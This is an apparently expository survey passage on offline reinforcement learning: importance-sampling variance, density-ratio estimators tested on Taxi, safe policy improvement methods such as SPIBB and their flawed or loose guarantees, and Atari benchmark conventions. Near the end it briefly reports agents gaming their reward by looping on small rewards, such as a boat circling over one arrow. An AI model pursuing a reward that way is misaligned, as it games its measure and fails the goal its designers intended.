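P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

Under μ, the environment's factors are the same. When we divide one probability by the other, they cancel, and only the policies' choices remain:

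w = [π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] · [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] · …

The estimate is the average of w times the return over the recorded episodes. Its expected value is the sum, over all possible episodes, of the weighted return times the episode's probability under μ. That probability cancels the denominator of w, leaving the sum of π's probabilities times the returns. This sum is J(π), the target policy's expected return, so the estimate is unbiased. The tester needs to know only the two policies' action probabilities, not how the environment works. But μ must have some chance of taking any action that π might take, because weighting can't correct for episodes that could never be recorded.

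The difficulty is that the product has so many factors. If the ratio is 1.2 at each of 100 decisions, the weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, but such an episode is extremely rare. In a typical episode, half the ratios are 1.2 and half are 0.8, so the weight is only 1.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13. The weights must average 1, so a few rare episodes have very large weights.

The mean squared weight for one decision is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. The decisions are independent, so the mean squared weight over T decisions is 1.04ᵀ, and the variance of the weight is 1.04ᵀ − 1. The last column of the table gives the number of recorded episodes needed to reduce the standard error of the average weight to 0.1.

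| Decisions per episode | Largest weight | Typical weight | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.82 | 48 |
| 100 | 83 million | 0.13 | about 5,000 |
| 400 | 5 × 10³¹ | 0.0003 | about 650 million |

Making the policies more alike only delays the problem. If the new driver chose the station 55% of the time instead of 60%, the mean squared weight per decision would be 1.01. After 400 decisions, the mean squared weight of the whole sequence would be about 54, roughly the level that the 60% driver reaches after 100.

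One way to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later choices can't affect a reward already received. This helps little with Taxi's 20-point reward, which comes at the end of the episode. Another way is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded returns but introduces a small bias. Neither change removes the exponential growth in general.

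High variance is a particular problem when the tester is looking for rare failures. Suppose the recorded taxi makes one illegal drop-off in every 1,000 episodes, and the new policy would make one in every 10. If the penalty for each is 10 points, the new policy loses an average of 1 point per episode. A record of 200 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no illegal drop-offs, in which case importance sampling estimates the loss as zero. If the record contains one, its weight is 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the estimated loss is 100 × 10/200 = 5 points. The estimator is unbiased, but it never gives an estimate close to the true loss of 1 point.

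### Building a model of the environment

A tester can also use the record to build a model of the environment instead of reweighting it. The tester counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, averages the rewards, and then calculates the target policy's value in the model. This method avoids multiplying a long series of probability ratios and doesn't require knowing the behaviour policy.

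In default Taxi, an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, so one trial is enough to learn it. A record that contains all 400 × 6 = 2,400 state-action combinations therefore gives a perfect model and an exact value for the policy. With rain, moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, so the tester has to estimate probabilities. After 100 trials of a move, the estimate of its 0.8 chance of going in the intended direction has a standard error of 0.04.

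The tester has to guess what happens after any combination of state and action that is missing from the record. If the target policy often uses those combinations, its estimated value depends mainly on the guesses. In an Atari game, a neural network has to replace the transition counts and predict the next frame. Each prediction becomes the starting point for another, so small errors can accumulate over a long episode.

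### Comparing time spent in each state

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, found another way to avoid the long product. A policy's average reward per step depends only on how much of its time it spends in each state and what it does there. If d(s) is the share of time that the target policy spends in state s, the average reward is

Σ d(s) · π(a|s) · r(s, a)

with the sum over all states and actions. To estimate it from the record, they give each recorded step a weight with just two factors:

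[ d(s) under π / d(s) under μ ] · [ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ]

The first factor, the state-density ratio, corrects for how often the behaviour policy was in the state, and the second corrects for what it did there. In the example with two stands, the recorded driver spends half the time at the station and the new driver spends 60%, so the density ratio is 1.2 at the station and 0.8 at the airport. No step can have a weight above 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, whether the record is 100 decisions long or 400.

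The tester doesn't know d(s) under π, because the target policy has never run. But over a long run, the share of time a policy spends in a state equals the share of its moves that lead into that state. So across all recorded transitions ending in a state, the average of (density ratio of the previous state) × (action ratio) must equal that state's density ratio.

We can check this for the station. Every recorded move to the station has an action ratio of 1.2. Half of these moves began at the station, where the density ratio is 1.2, and half at the airport, where it is 0.8. The average product of the two ratios is 1.2 × (1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.2, which matches the station's density ratio. The same calculation for the airport gives 0.8. If we had guessed that both density ratios were 1, the station's result would have been 1.2 instead of 1, and we'd know the guess was wrong.

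In a small grid-world there is one such equation per state. For larger problems, Liu and colleagues search for the density ratios that minimize the worst imbalance over a set of functions that weight the states. They prove that, with unlimited data, this worst imbalance limits the error in the estimated reward if the set includes the target policy's true value function.

The paper illustrates the gain with a ring of states around which an agent can step in either direction. The behaviour policy usually steps clockwise, and the target policy steps anticlockwise with the same probability. If that probability is 60%, the mean squared weight of a 100-step trajectory is about 5 million. But both policies spend the same amount of time in every state, so all the density ratios are 1, and the mean squared weight of a single step is 1.17 however long the trajectory is.

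The method still needs coverage, as importance sampling does, and it relies heavily on the Markov assumption. Kallus and Uehara (2020), in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied target policies defined as adjustments to the behaviour policy. If the future can depend on the whole history, the lowest mean squared error that a well-behaved estimator can reach with a large record grows exponentially with episode length. Under the Markov assumption, it grows no faster than the square of the length, as long as the density and action ratios stay bounded.

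### The endless taxi

Liu and colleagues designed their method for tasks that never end, so they changed Taxi to run indefinitely, with passengers appearing and disappearing at random at the four corners of the grid. Each corner either has a passenger or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the taxi is either empty or carrying someone to one of four destinations. With 25 squares, that makes 25 × 16 × 5 = 2,000 states. The taxi earns 20 points for each successful pick-up and each correct drop-off, and loses 1 point for any other step. The rules as described have no special penalty for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, which is the only hazard in the standard game.

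The target policy was the result of 1,000 rounds of Q-learning. For the behaviour policy, they took the policy from the same training run after 950 rounds, or a mixture of the two. They then compared their estimates with those from several other methods:

- importance sampling with normalised weights, both for whole trajectories and step by step
- a model built from the record
- the plain average of the recorded rewards
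- an "oracle" that averages rewards from runs of the target policy itself

Each method's score was its mean squared error. The average reward over many simulated runs of the target policy served as the true value, although 2,000 states are few enough to calculate it exactly.

For average reward, the density-ratio method did almost as well as the oracle and better than everything else, including the model. Its estimates of the share of time spent in each state also closely matched the true values. The tests with discounted reward used 200 trajectories of 400 steps with γ = 0.99 as the standard setting. Importance sampling got worse as trajectories became longer or γ came closer to 1, while the density-ratio method improved with longer trajectories and changed little with γ. The method had similar advantages in balancing a pendulum and controlling simulated traffic lights.

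This experiment is a hard test of how well an estimator handles long trajectories, but it is easy in other respects. The target and behaviour policies are 50 rounds apart in a training run of 1,000, so they probably agree in most states, and the logged data show most of what the target policy would do. The data are also plentiful, since 200 trajectories of 400 steps contain 80,000 steps, an average of 40 for each of the 2,000 states.

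People usually want to evaluate a policy learned from recorded data because it differs from the old one. An estimator that works for two similar policies may fail when they differ more, because the density ratios become large and the data lack some of the relevant states. The experiment is better evidence against trajectory importance sampling than for the density ratio, because if importance sampling performs poorly on two policies this similar, it can only do worse on policies that differ more.

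### Later tests on the same taxi

*Batch Stationary Distribution Estimation* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reused the endless taxi with the same target and behaviour policies, but withheld the behaviour policy's action probabilities from the estimators. This is realistic, since a physician's records show which treatment each patient received but not how likely the physician was to choose it. The older methods need these probabilities, so Wen and colleagues first had to estimate them with behaviour cloning.

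Their own method doesn't need these probabilities. It compares the time spent on state-action pairs instead of on states alone. For every recorded transition, it draws the next action from the target policy. It then starts with a guess at the ratios and repeatedly passes them along the transitions until they settle. Each pass changes the ratios only part of the way, to keep sampling errors from building up. This method had the lowest error across the settings they tried. The method of Liu and colleagues did worse on Taxi when the behaviour policy was unknown, so some of its original success depended on information that many real records lack.

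Kallus and Uehara kept the 2,000-state taxi but chose different policies. They trained a behaviour policy with 150 rounds of Q-learning and derived two target policies from it. One multiplies the probabilities of the six actions by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and rescales them to sum to 1, so no action becomes more than three times as likely in any state. The other shifts the number of the chosen action by an amount that depends on the state. The shift is zero in only about a sixth of the states, so this target policy differs from the behaviour policy far more than in the original experiment.

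Each experiment used one unbroken recorded trajectory of between 10,000 and 100,000 steps and was repeated 60 times. The experiments compared the density-ratio method with an estimate based on Q-values alone and with a combination of the two. The combined estimator starts from the value that the estimated Q-values predict. For each recorded step, it calculates the difference between the prediction and what followed, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then corrects the starting value using the average of these differences, weighted by the density and action ratios.

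If the Q-values are right, the differences average out to zero whatever the density ratios are. If the ratios are right, the correction cancels the error in the Q-values. Kallus and Uehara tested this by adding random noise, with a mean of 3, to one set of estimates at a time. The Q-value and density-ratio methods each failed when the noise was added to their own estimates, but the combined estimator remained accurate in both cases. It offers no protection if both sets of estimates are wrong, and for the policy with rescaled probabilities it also needs a good estimate of the behaviour policy. In Taxi, they could estimate that policy by counting actions in each state, which is much harder when states rarely repeat.

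"Taxi" in a results table can thus refer to several different problems. A reader needs to know whether the episode ends, which actions carry a penalty and how much the policies differ. RL-CSuite, for instance, has another endless version, in which a new passenger appears after each delivery and the rewards are −10, 0 and 20. An ordinary move there has a reward of 0, so the average reward per step isn't comparable with that on Liu and colleagues' version.

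### Estimators beyond the grid

In *AVG-DICE*, Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a newer estimator on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on simulated walking robots, but not on Taxi. The robots' states are continuous, so a method can't keep a separate ratio for each state and has to use a neural network. For tasks with a finite choice of actions, the behaviour policy mixed 70% target policy with 30% random actions. For the robots, it was the target policy with twice the variance in its actions.

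Their method again uses the products of action ratios, but averages them by state. Each time a state appears in the record, the product of the ratios so far, discounted by the number of steps, gives one noisy measurement of how much more often the target policy would visit that state. A network learns to predict the average of these measurements by ordinary regression, which is simpler than searching for the worst imbalance.

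With 4,000 recorded steps and a discount factor of 0.95, the new method had the lowest error on most tasks and was competitive on the rest. Surprisingly, most existing density-ratio estimators were less accurate than off-policy temporal-difference learning, a simple baseline that learns the target policy's Q-values from recorded transitions without correcting for the difference in states visited. An earlier study had found the same. Success on a 2,000-state grid, where a table can hold every ratio, was therefore a poor predictor of how these methods would perform with neural networks.

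The new method lost its lead on the walking robot when the discount factor changed. Che and colleagues point out that changing it alters every value the network has to predict. Growth in the weights may be another reason. With a discount factor of γ, each step multiplies the mean squared weight by γ² times the growth from the action ratios. For the driver who chooses the station 60% of the time, this factor is 0.95² × 1.04 ≈ 0.94 when γ = 0.95, so the mean squared weight shrinks and the variance stays under control. When γ = 0.99, the factor is about 1.02, and the mean squared weight grows exponentially again.

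Che and colleagues recommend retuning the method for each discount factor. They chose the settings that gave the smallest error against the target policy's true value, but used settings from earlier papers for the competing estimators. Someone with only recorded data doesn't have the true value, so they can't tune an estimator this way. They face the same problem if they want to use its estimates to choose among policies.

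## Improving on a recorded policy without doing worse: tests on grid-worlds

Estimates of a new policy's value are least reliable where it departs furthest from the recorded policy. A learner can reduce this problem by departing from the recorded policy only where the data contain enough evidence. Safe policy improvement aims to improve on the recorded policy without doing worse, and researchers have tested it mostly in small worlds where they can count every state and action.

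### The goal

The learner receives a dataset and the baseline policy that produced it. It must output a policy whose expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ below the baseline's. An exact copy of the baseline always meets this condition, so the task is to find the best policy that meets it.

This condition can't be checked directly because the true environment is unknown. Laroche and colleagues start from a model estimated by counting transitions in the record. They then define a set of plausible models whose probabilities and rewards lie within a margin of the estimates. The margin for each state-action pair shrinks with the square root of its visit count, and it is wide enough for the set to contain the true environment with probability 1 − δ. The ideal policy has the highest return in the estimated model among those that lose at most ζ against the baseline in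 every plausible model. Finding it exactly would take far too long, so they use an approximate method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB).

### How SPIBB works

The user chooses a threshold, N, for the number of visits. The method then has five steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the record.
2. Mark every pair with too few visits, as set by N, as uncertain.
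3. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated Q-value.
5. Recalculate the Q-values for the new policy in the estimated model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the record contains 40 visits to a state with four actions, and the threshold is 10. The Q-values and baseline probabilities in the table come from an example by Laroche and colleagues.

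| Action | Visits | Estimated Q-value | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-only variant | Soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 16 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| C | 12 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| D | 8 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Estimated value of the state | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

A greedy learner would always choose D, although D's high estimate comes from eight trials. SPIBB leaves the probabilities of A and D unchanged and moves B's 40% to C, the better of the two well-tested actions.

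The lower-only variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. It therefore drops A, which looks bad, and gives A's 10% to C. This variant has no guarantee, because four unlucky trials could make a good action look bad.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the sharp threshold with a budget for change in each state:

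Σ e(s, a) · | new(a|s) − baseline(a|s) | ≤ ε

The sum is over the actions, e is the margin of error for each pair and ε is the budget. The table uses a margin of 1/√visits and a budget of 0.2. Moving A's 10% to D uses 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.354) ≈ 0.085 of the budget. The rest allows another 19 percentage points to move from B to D. With four times as many visits, the margins would halve and the same budget would allow twice as much change. Unlike SPIBB, the soft version can raise D's probability before D reaches the threshold, but only by a limited amount.

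### How much data the guarantee demands

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, SPIBB loses no more against the baseline than

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √[ (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ) ]

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest absolute value that a state can have. If we leave out the predicted improvement, which nobody knows in advance, the threshold for a chosen loss is

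N = 32V² / [ζ²(1 − γ)²] · ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

Taxi has 500 states and 6 actions. With γ = 0.95, a confidence level of 90% and an allowed loss of one tenth of V, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is about 358. SPIBB would therefore need about 458 million visits to a state-action pair before it could change the policy there. An agent can encounter 2,400 pairs in Taxi, so SPIBB would need a dataset of more than a trillion steps to be able to change the policy at all of them. The standard setting in the first endless-taxi experiments was 80,000 steps.

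An allowed loss of one tenth of V is also generous. A taxi that made illegal drop-offs forever would have a discounted return of −10/0.05 = −200, so V is 200 and the allowed loss is 20 points, as much as the reward for a delivery. Reducing the allowed loss to 1 point would multiply the required visits by 400.

In experiments, researchers instead choose a threshold by hand, usually between 3 and 200 visits, and accept the resulting allowed loss. With a threshold of 20 in the five-by-five grid-world of Laroche and colleagues, the allowed loss at 95% confidence is about 128, although no return there exceeds 1. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) ran SPIBB on Taxi with a threshold of 200 and calculated an allowed loss of about 2,895. Under the usual rules, a taxi that made an illegal drop-off at each of 200 steps would lose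 2,000 points, so the guarantee does not rule out even that policy.

The number of required visits is high partly because of the term 2^S, which allows for an action that might lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating a transition with many possible outcomes as a chain of two-way branches. At each branch, the agent either reaches a particular state or moves on to the next branch. The logarithm becomes ln(8·S²·A²/δ), or about 20 in the Taxi example, and the required visits fall from 458 million to 26 million per state-action pair.

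A sharper bound for two-way branches further reduces the number of visits required. But even for a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, Wienhöft and colleagues needed more than 10 million visits per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice. Most of that number comes from the factor of 1.28 million, which depends on the allowed loss and the discount factor, not on the size of the world.

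They also compared thresholds that allow the same loss under the old and new formulas. With the new formula's sharper bound, SPIBB began to improve on the grid-world's baseline with about half as much data. SPIBB was unchanged, so the gain came entirely from a lower threshold, which a user could also have chosen by hand.

### Testing on thousands of records

Because the formulas provide so little information at practical thresholds, the case for SPIBB rests on experiments. In the grid-world of Laroche and colleagues, a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time and backwards 5% of the time. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the opposite corner, and discounting makes it worth more the sooner the agent arrives. The baseline's expected return is 0.4 and the best policy's is 0.6.

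Each record contained between 10 and 10,000 trips made by the baseline. For each record size, all the methods learned from the same 100,000 records. The table compares the methods with the baseline on mean performance across all runs and across the worst 1% of runs (the 1% CVaR).

| Method | Treatment of scarce data | Mean | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RL | None; finds the best policy in the estimated model | Above the baseline, but far from the best | Often catastrophic |
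| HCPI | Uses importance sampling to find a lower bound on each candidate's return | Slightly above Basic RL on large records | Nearly safe |
| Robust MDP | Maximises the return in the worst plausible model | Below Basic RL | Too low to appear on the graph |
| RaMDP | Subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions | Among the two best | Below the baseline on small records |
| SPIBB | Copies the baseline | Close behind the two best | Safe, with slight exceptions on the smallest records |
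| Lower-only SPIBB | Never raises the probability of an uncertain action | Among the two best | Above the baseline |

Basic RL sometimes failed even on very large records, because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large record may contain only one or two trials of them, as in the example with 1,000 and 3 trials. The Robust MDP policies failed because they were too cautious. They stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

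RaMDP's good mean performance depended on a very precise setting of κ in its penalty, κ/√visits. The method worked well at 0.003, but at 0.004 the agent was too cautious to approach the goal, and at 0.002 the method behaved like Basic RL. The theory behind the method implies a κ of about 100. HCPI worked best with a confidence level of only 10%. SPIBB was less sensitive to its setting, since a higher threshold slowed its improvement but kept it safe.

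A single grid could favour one method by accident, so the experimenters also generated random decision processes. Each has 50 states and 4 actions, every action leads to one of four states, and the goal is the state that is hardest to reach. They built baselines at set levels between a random policy and the best one, and put all results on a common scale:

score = [ J(new) − J(baseline) ] / [ J(best) − J(baseline) ]

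A score of 0 means the learned policy matches the baseline, and 1 means it matches the best policy. When the baseline was poor, only a tenth of the way from random to best, Basic RL and RaMDP had the best mean performance and safety, while SPIBB was too cautious when the record was small. With a baseline nine tenths of the way to best, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. Sarafian and colleagues had found the same pattern with two actions.

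"Safe" is a little generous here, because Laroche and colleagues still count a score of −0.5 as good with the strong baseline. That baseline is already nine-tenths of the way from a random policy to the best one, so a score of −0.5 means losing 5% of the whole distance. They say their theorem predicts such a loss, but at these thresholds it would allow a far larger one.

The lower-only variant did better than plain SPIBB in most tests, although it has no guarantee. A competent baseline mostly avoids poor actions, so a rarely tried action that looks bad probably is bad. When the experimenters collected the grid-world data with a random policy instead, plain SPIBB did slightly better. Basic RL also became safe with 100 trips, because random data contain more trials of the actions that the baseline rarely takes.

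On random decision processes with the strong baseline, Nadjahi and colleagues found that their soft version beat both SPIBB methods in mean performance and in the worst 1% of runs. In the worst 0.1% of runs, it did slightly worse than the baseline, but only when the baseline was strongest and the record contained fewer than 20 trips.

### A flaw in the soft version's proof

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the soft version isn't provably safe, contrary to the claim by Nadjahi and colleagues. Their proof assumed that, on average, the margin of error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the margin at the current one. With γ = 0.95, the margin would have to grow by less than about 5% per step.

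Their counterexample is a state with one action that leads to several final states with equal probability. If there are two final states and the record has 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so it is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large for the final states as for the first. Such branching is common. In random decision processes, Scholl and colleagues found that the assumption never held for every pair when the discount factor was above 0.6.

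The flaw does not affect SPIBB's own guarantee. Scholl and colleagues repaired the soft version by also requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the average returns recorded after each action. The loss is then at most ε·G/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where G is the largest absolute return.

They compared the corrected version with eight other methods, using 10,000 runs on random decision processes and 10,000 on Wet Chicken. In this problem, a boat on a five-by-five stretch of river earns more the closer it is to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline scored 29.8, a random policy 20.7 and the best policy 43.1.

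Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, generally had the best mean performance, while methods that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. Within the SPIBB family, a new lower-only form of the soft version did best on both measures, but it again has no guarantee. The corrected version did slightly worse than the flawed one.

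Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods' settings for performance, which made the guarantees worthless. All the soft methods used δ = 1, a confidence level of zero. For Wet Chicken, the corrected version had a budget of ε = 1, which allows a loss of 40/0.05 = 800 points even though returns lie between 0 and 80.

They therefore ran Wet Chicken again with settings that made the guarantees useful. The soft methods now had an allowed loss of 8 points, and the baseline, which acted at random more often, scored 29.5. The table shows the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs.

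| Steps in the record | Corrected soft version | Same, with margins based on variance | DUIPI | Level guaranteed by DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

DUIPI estimates the variance of each Q-value and subtracts a multiple of its square root. With 500,000 steps, it produced a good policy and an informative guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that errors are normally distributed and ignores correlations between them, so it is weaker than it appears. Both soft versions guaranteed only 21.5, far below the baseline. The bounds were supposed to hold in at least 99% of runs and held in all of them, which suggests they were looser than necessary.

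Even these results took a million steps of data, an average of 8,000 for each of the 125 state-action pairs. SPIBB is not in the table because, for the same allowed loss, it would have needed about 2 million visits to a pair before changing the recorded policy.

### Adding knowledge about the environment

Recent work tries to get more from each record by using facts the user already knows. Engelen and colleagues pool data from different states. If a robot slips with the same probability everywhere on a grid, a slip in one square is evidence about all the others, so the method can add the counts from every square. The user has to know which probabilities are equal, but not their values.

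Their second technique removes actions before using any data. It discards an action if its best possible outcome is still worse than the worst possible outcome of another choice. In default Taxi, for example, an illegal drop-off only loses points, so it can never be part of the best policy.

Engelen and colleagues tested the two techniques, removing actions and pooling, in five environments with 1,024 random seeds each. Taxi was the only environment in which both had an effect. Removing actions allowed SPIBB to reach the same performance on Taxi with about a hundredth of the data, and combining the techniques helped most. But in the worst runs on Taxi, the new policy did worse than the baseline, and pooling made the drop larger because one wrong estimate then affects many states. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced this problem. Engelen and colleagues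 point out that all the losses were within the allowed amount, but the allowance on Taxi was 2,895 points, so staying within it is little reassurance.

SPIBB also depends on the baseline being safe to copy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) removes this assumption by combining SPIBB with a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to lead to states labelled unsafe. The user supplies the labels, a target to reach and a list of possible transitions, and the method uses the record to calculate a range for each transition's probability. It then uses the least favourable values in those ranges to calculate each action's risk of failing to reach the target safely, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. SPIBB may use only actions below a risk limit, and the method removes all others from the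 baseline before SPIBB copies it.

In 1,000 runs on each of four benchmarks, the shield helped most when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, a seven-by-seven maze with two ghosts, the average over the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average over all unshielded runs at every dataset size. The baseline in the maze moved at random half the time, so copying it was dangerous and the shield had a lot to correct. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

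Galesloot and colleagues apply the shield's risk limit to each decision separately to keep the calculation manageable. With a 20% limit, as in three of the benchmarks, an agent could take three actions in a row that each carry a 19% immediate risk. Every action is within the limit, but the agent has a 47% chance of ending up in an unsafe state.

### Why small worlds suit the question, and where counting fails

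To support a claim at 95% confidence that a method does worse than the baseline on at most one dataset in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 datasets without a failure. In a 25-state grid, 100,000 repetitions are practical, and the worst 1% still contains 1,000 runs. Testers can also compute each policy's value exactly, so a low score reflects a bad policy and not an unlucky test.

Both advantages shrink quickly as the world grows. The maze with two ghosts already has 49³ = 117,649 states, because the agent and each ghost can be on any of 49 squares. A third ghost would raise the number to about 5.8 million. Most states would then rarely or never appear in a record, and SPIBB would copy the baseline almost everywhere.

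Laroche and colleagues tried SPIBB on a simulated helicopter whose state is its position and speed in two dimensions. Such continuous states practically never recur, so almost every exact count would be 0 or 1. The researchers therefore used "pseudo-counts", which also include similar experiences. Each recorded step with the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance is more than 1. For example, a step at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the count.

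The SPIBB experiments combined the pseudo-counts with a deep Q-network. Ordinary offline training did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. With SPIBB, the mean score was above the baseline from a threshold of 1, and the worst 10% of runs were above it from a threshold of 8. But the 300 runs for each setting came from only 20 datasets, each used for 15 training runs, so two unlucky datasets could account for the entire worst 10%. The test flights used for scoring also added some noise, so even the fixed baseline seemed to have good and bad runs.

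The guarantee does not cover pseudo-counts, which are only as good as the distance measure they use. Laroche and colleagues deliberately chose a helicopter task where ordinary distance makes sense, since nearby positions at similar speeds call for similar actions. In a video game, a few pixels can separate a safe position from a fatal one, so two images that are close by this measure may need opposite actions.

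## Atari games as a test environment and the datasets recorded from them

In 2013, Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling released the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which lets a program play dozens of emulated games from the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) give three reasons for using the games as tests: they are varied, people find them challenging, and their designers were not trying to favour any learning method. A player rarely sees exactly the same sequence of frames twice, so an offline method has to judge situations that are missing from its dataset.

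### What the agent sees and does

The screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and the console redraws it about 60 times a second. The agent has 18 actions, which combine nine joystick positions with the fire button pressed or released. Its reward is the change in the score. ALE also provides the number of remaining lives and the contents of the console's 128 bytes of memory.

The console's 128 bytes of memory can take 2^1,024 values, or about 10^308. A game reaches only a tiny share of these, but that is still far too many states to list in a table. Machado and colleagues note that the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to work out the next state. A still from Pong, however, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so a single image is not enough.

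Researchers usually simplify the task before the agent starts to learn. With frame skipping, the emulator repeats each chosen action for several frames, often four, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60. The console draws some objects only in every other frame, so many agents merge two successive frames into one picture. With frame stacking, the agent receives the last few pictures together so that it can detect motion. A common version uses four grey pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers per decision.

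Rewards need adjusting too, because one game may award single points and another thousands. Reward clipping replaces every reward with −1, 0 or 1, depending on its sign, so that the same training settings can work in all games. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks in six rows, where each brick is worth 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 or 7 points, depending on its row. After clipping, every brick is worth 1, so the agent has no incentive to aim for the valuable rows, although its published score uses the original points. Clipping also makes a huge loss look the same as a small one, which is a drawback for studying rare disasters.

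Even the full score can be a poor measure of how well an agent plays. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a person would consider the main goal. The boat in the DeepMind grid-worlds did the same by going back and forth over one arrow.

### Comparing scores between games

Raw scores can't be averaged across games, so most papers convert them to human-normalised scores:

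score = (agent − random) / (human − random) × 100%

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the human reference is someone who has played for two hours.

*Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports scores for the maze game Amidar. Random play earns 6 points, the human player 1,720 and DQN 1,269. DQN's normalised score is therefore (1,269 − 6) / (1,720 − 6), or 74%. A much newer agent, BTR + RISE, earns 14,387 points, or 839%.

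The reference scores vary between papers. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists a human score of 1,540 for Amidar, which would raise DQN's result from 74% to 82%.

Averages can also mislead because some games allow much higher percentages than others. With the reference scores in *Turning Sand to Gold*, a perfect 21–0 win at Pong scores 118%. Breakout has two walls of bricks worth 432 points each, and a perfect 864 scores about 3,280% because the human reference is only 28 points. An agent that played Breakout perfectly and Pong at random would average 1,640% over the two games. Many papers therefore report the median or another statistic that a few very high scores can't dominate.

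### A player that never looks at the screen

The emulator is deterministic in almost all the games. Each of these games starts in the same state every time, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. An agent can therefore do well by memorising a sequence of actions, without learning to respond to what happens.

The Brute is a program written to exploit this. It builds a tree of every history of actions and pictures it has encountered, along with the rewards that followed. As in default Taxi, trying an action once in a given situation is enough to learn its result. The Brute replays the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. It doesn't learn what an enemy or a ball looks like, and nothing it learns from one history carries over to a similar one.

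Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN in five games, giving each program 50 million frames of play. They then repeated the comparison with sticky actions, which are explained below. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
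| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. It hardly scored in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road to earn a point, probably because occasional random actions seldom produce a complete crossing. In an earlier test with a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

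Sticky actions are a small source of randomness that Machado and colleagues added to ALE. At every frame, the emulator repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent keeps asking for the new action, the average delay is 0.25/0.75, or a third of a frame, less than six thousandths of a second. This barely affects a player who reacts to the screen. But if a memorised sequence changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Once a late move alters the picture, the Brute may face a history it has never seen.

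With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed by no more than 11%. Offline learning can have the same weakness, because in a deterministic game a learner could match the score of one excellent recorded episode by copying its actions in order, yet be unable to recover from any disturbance.

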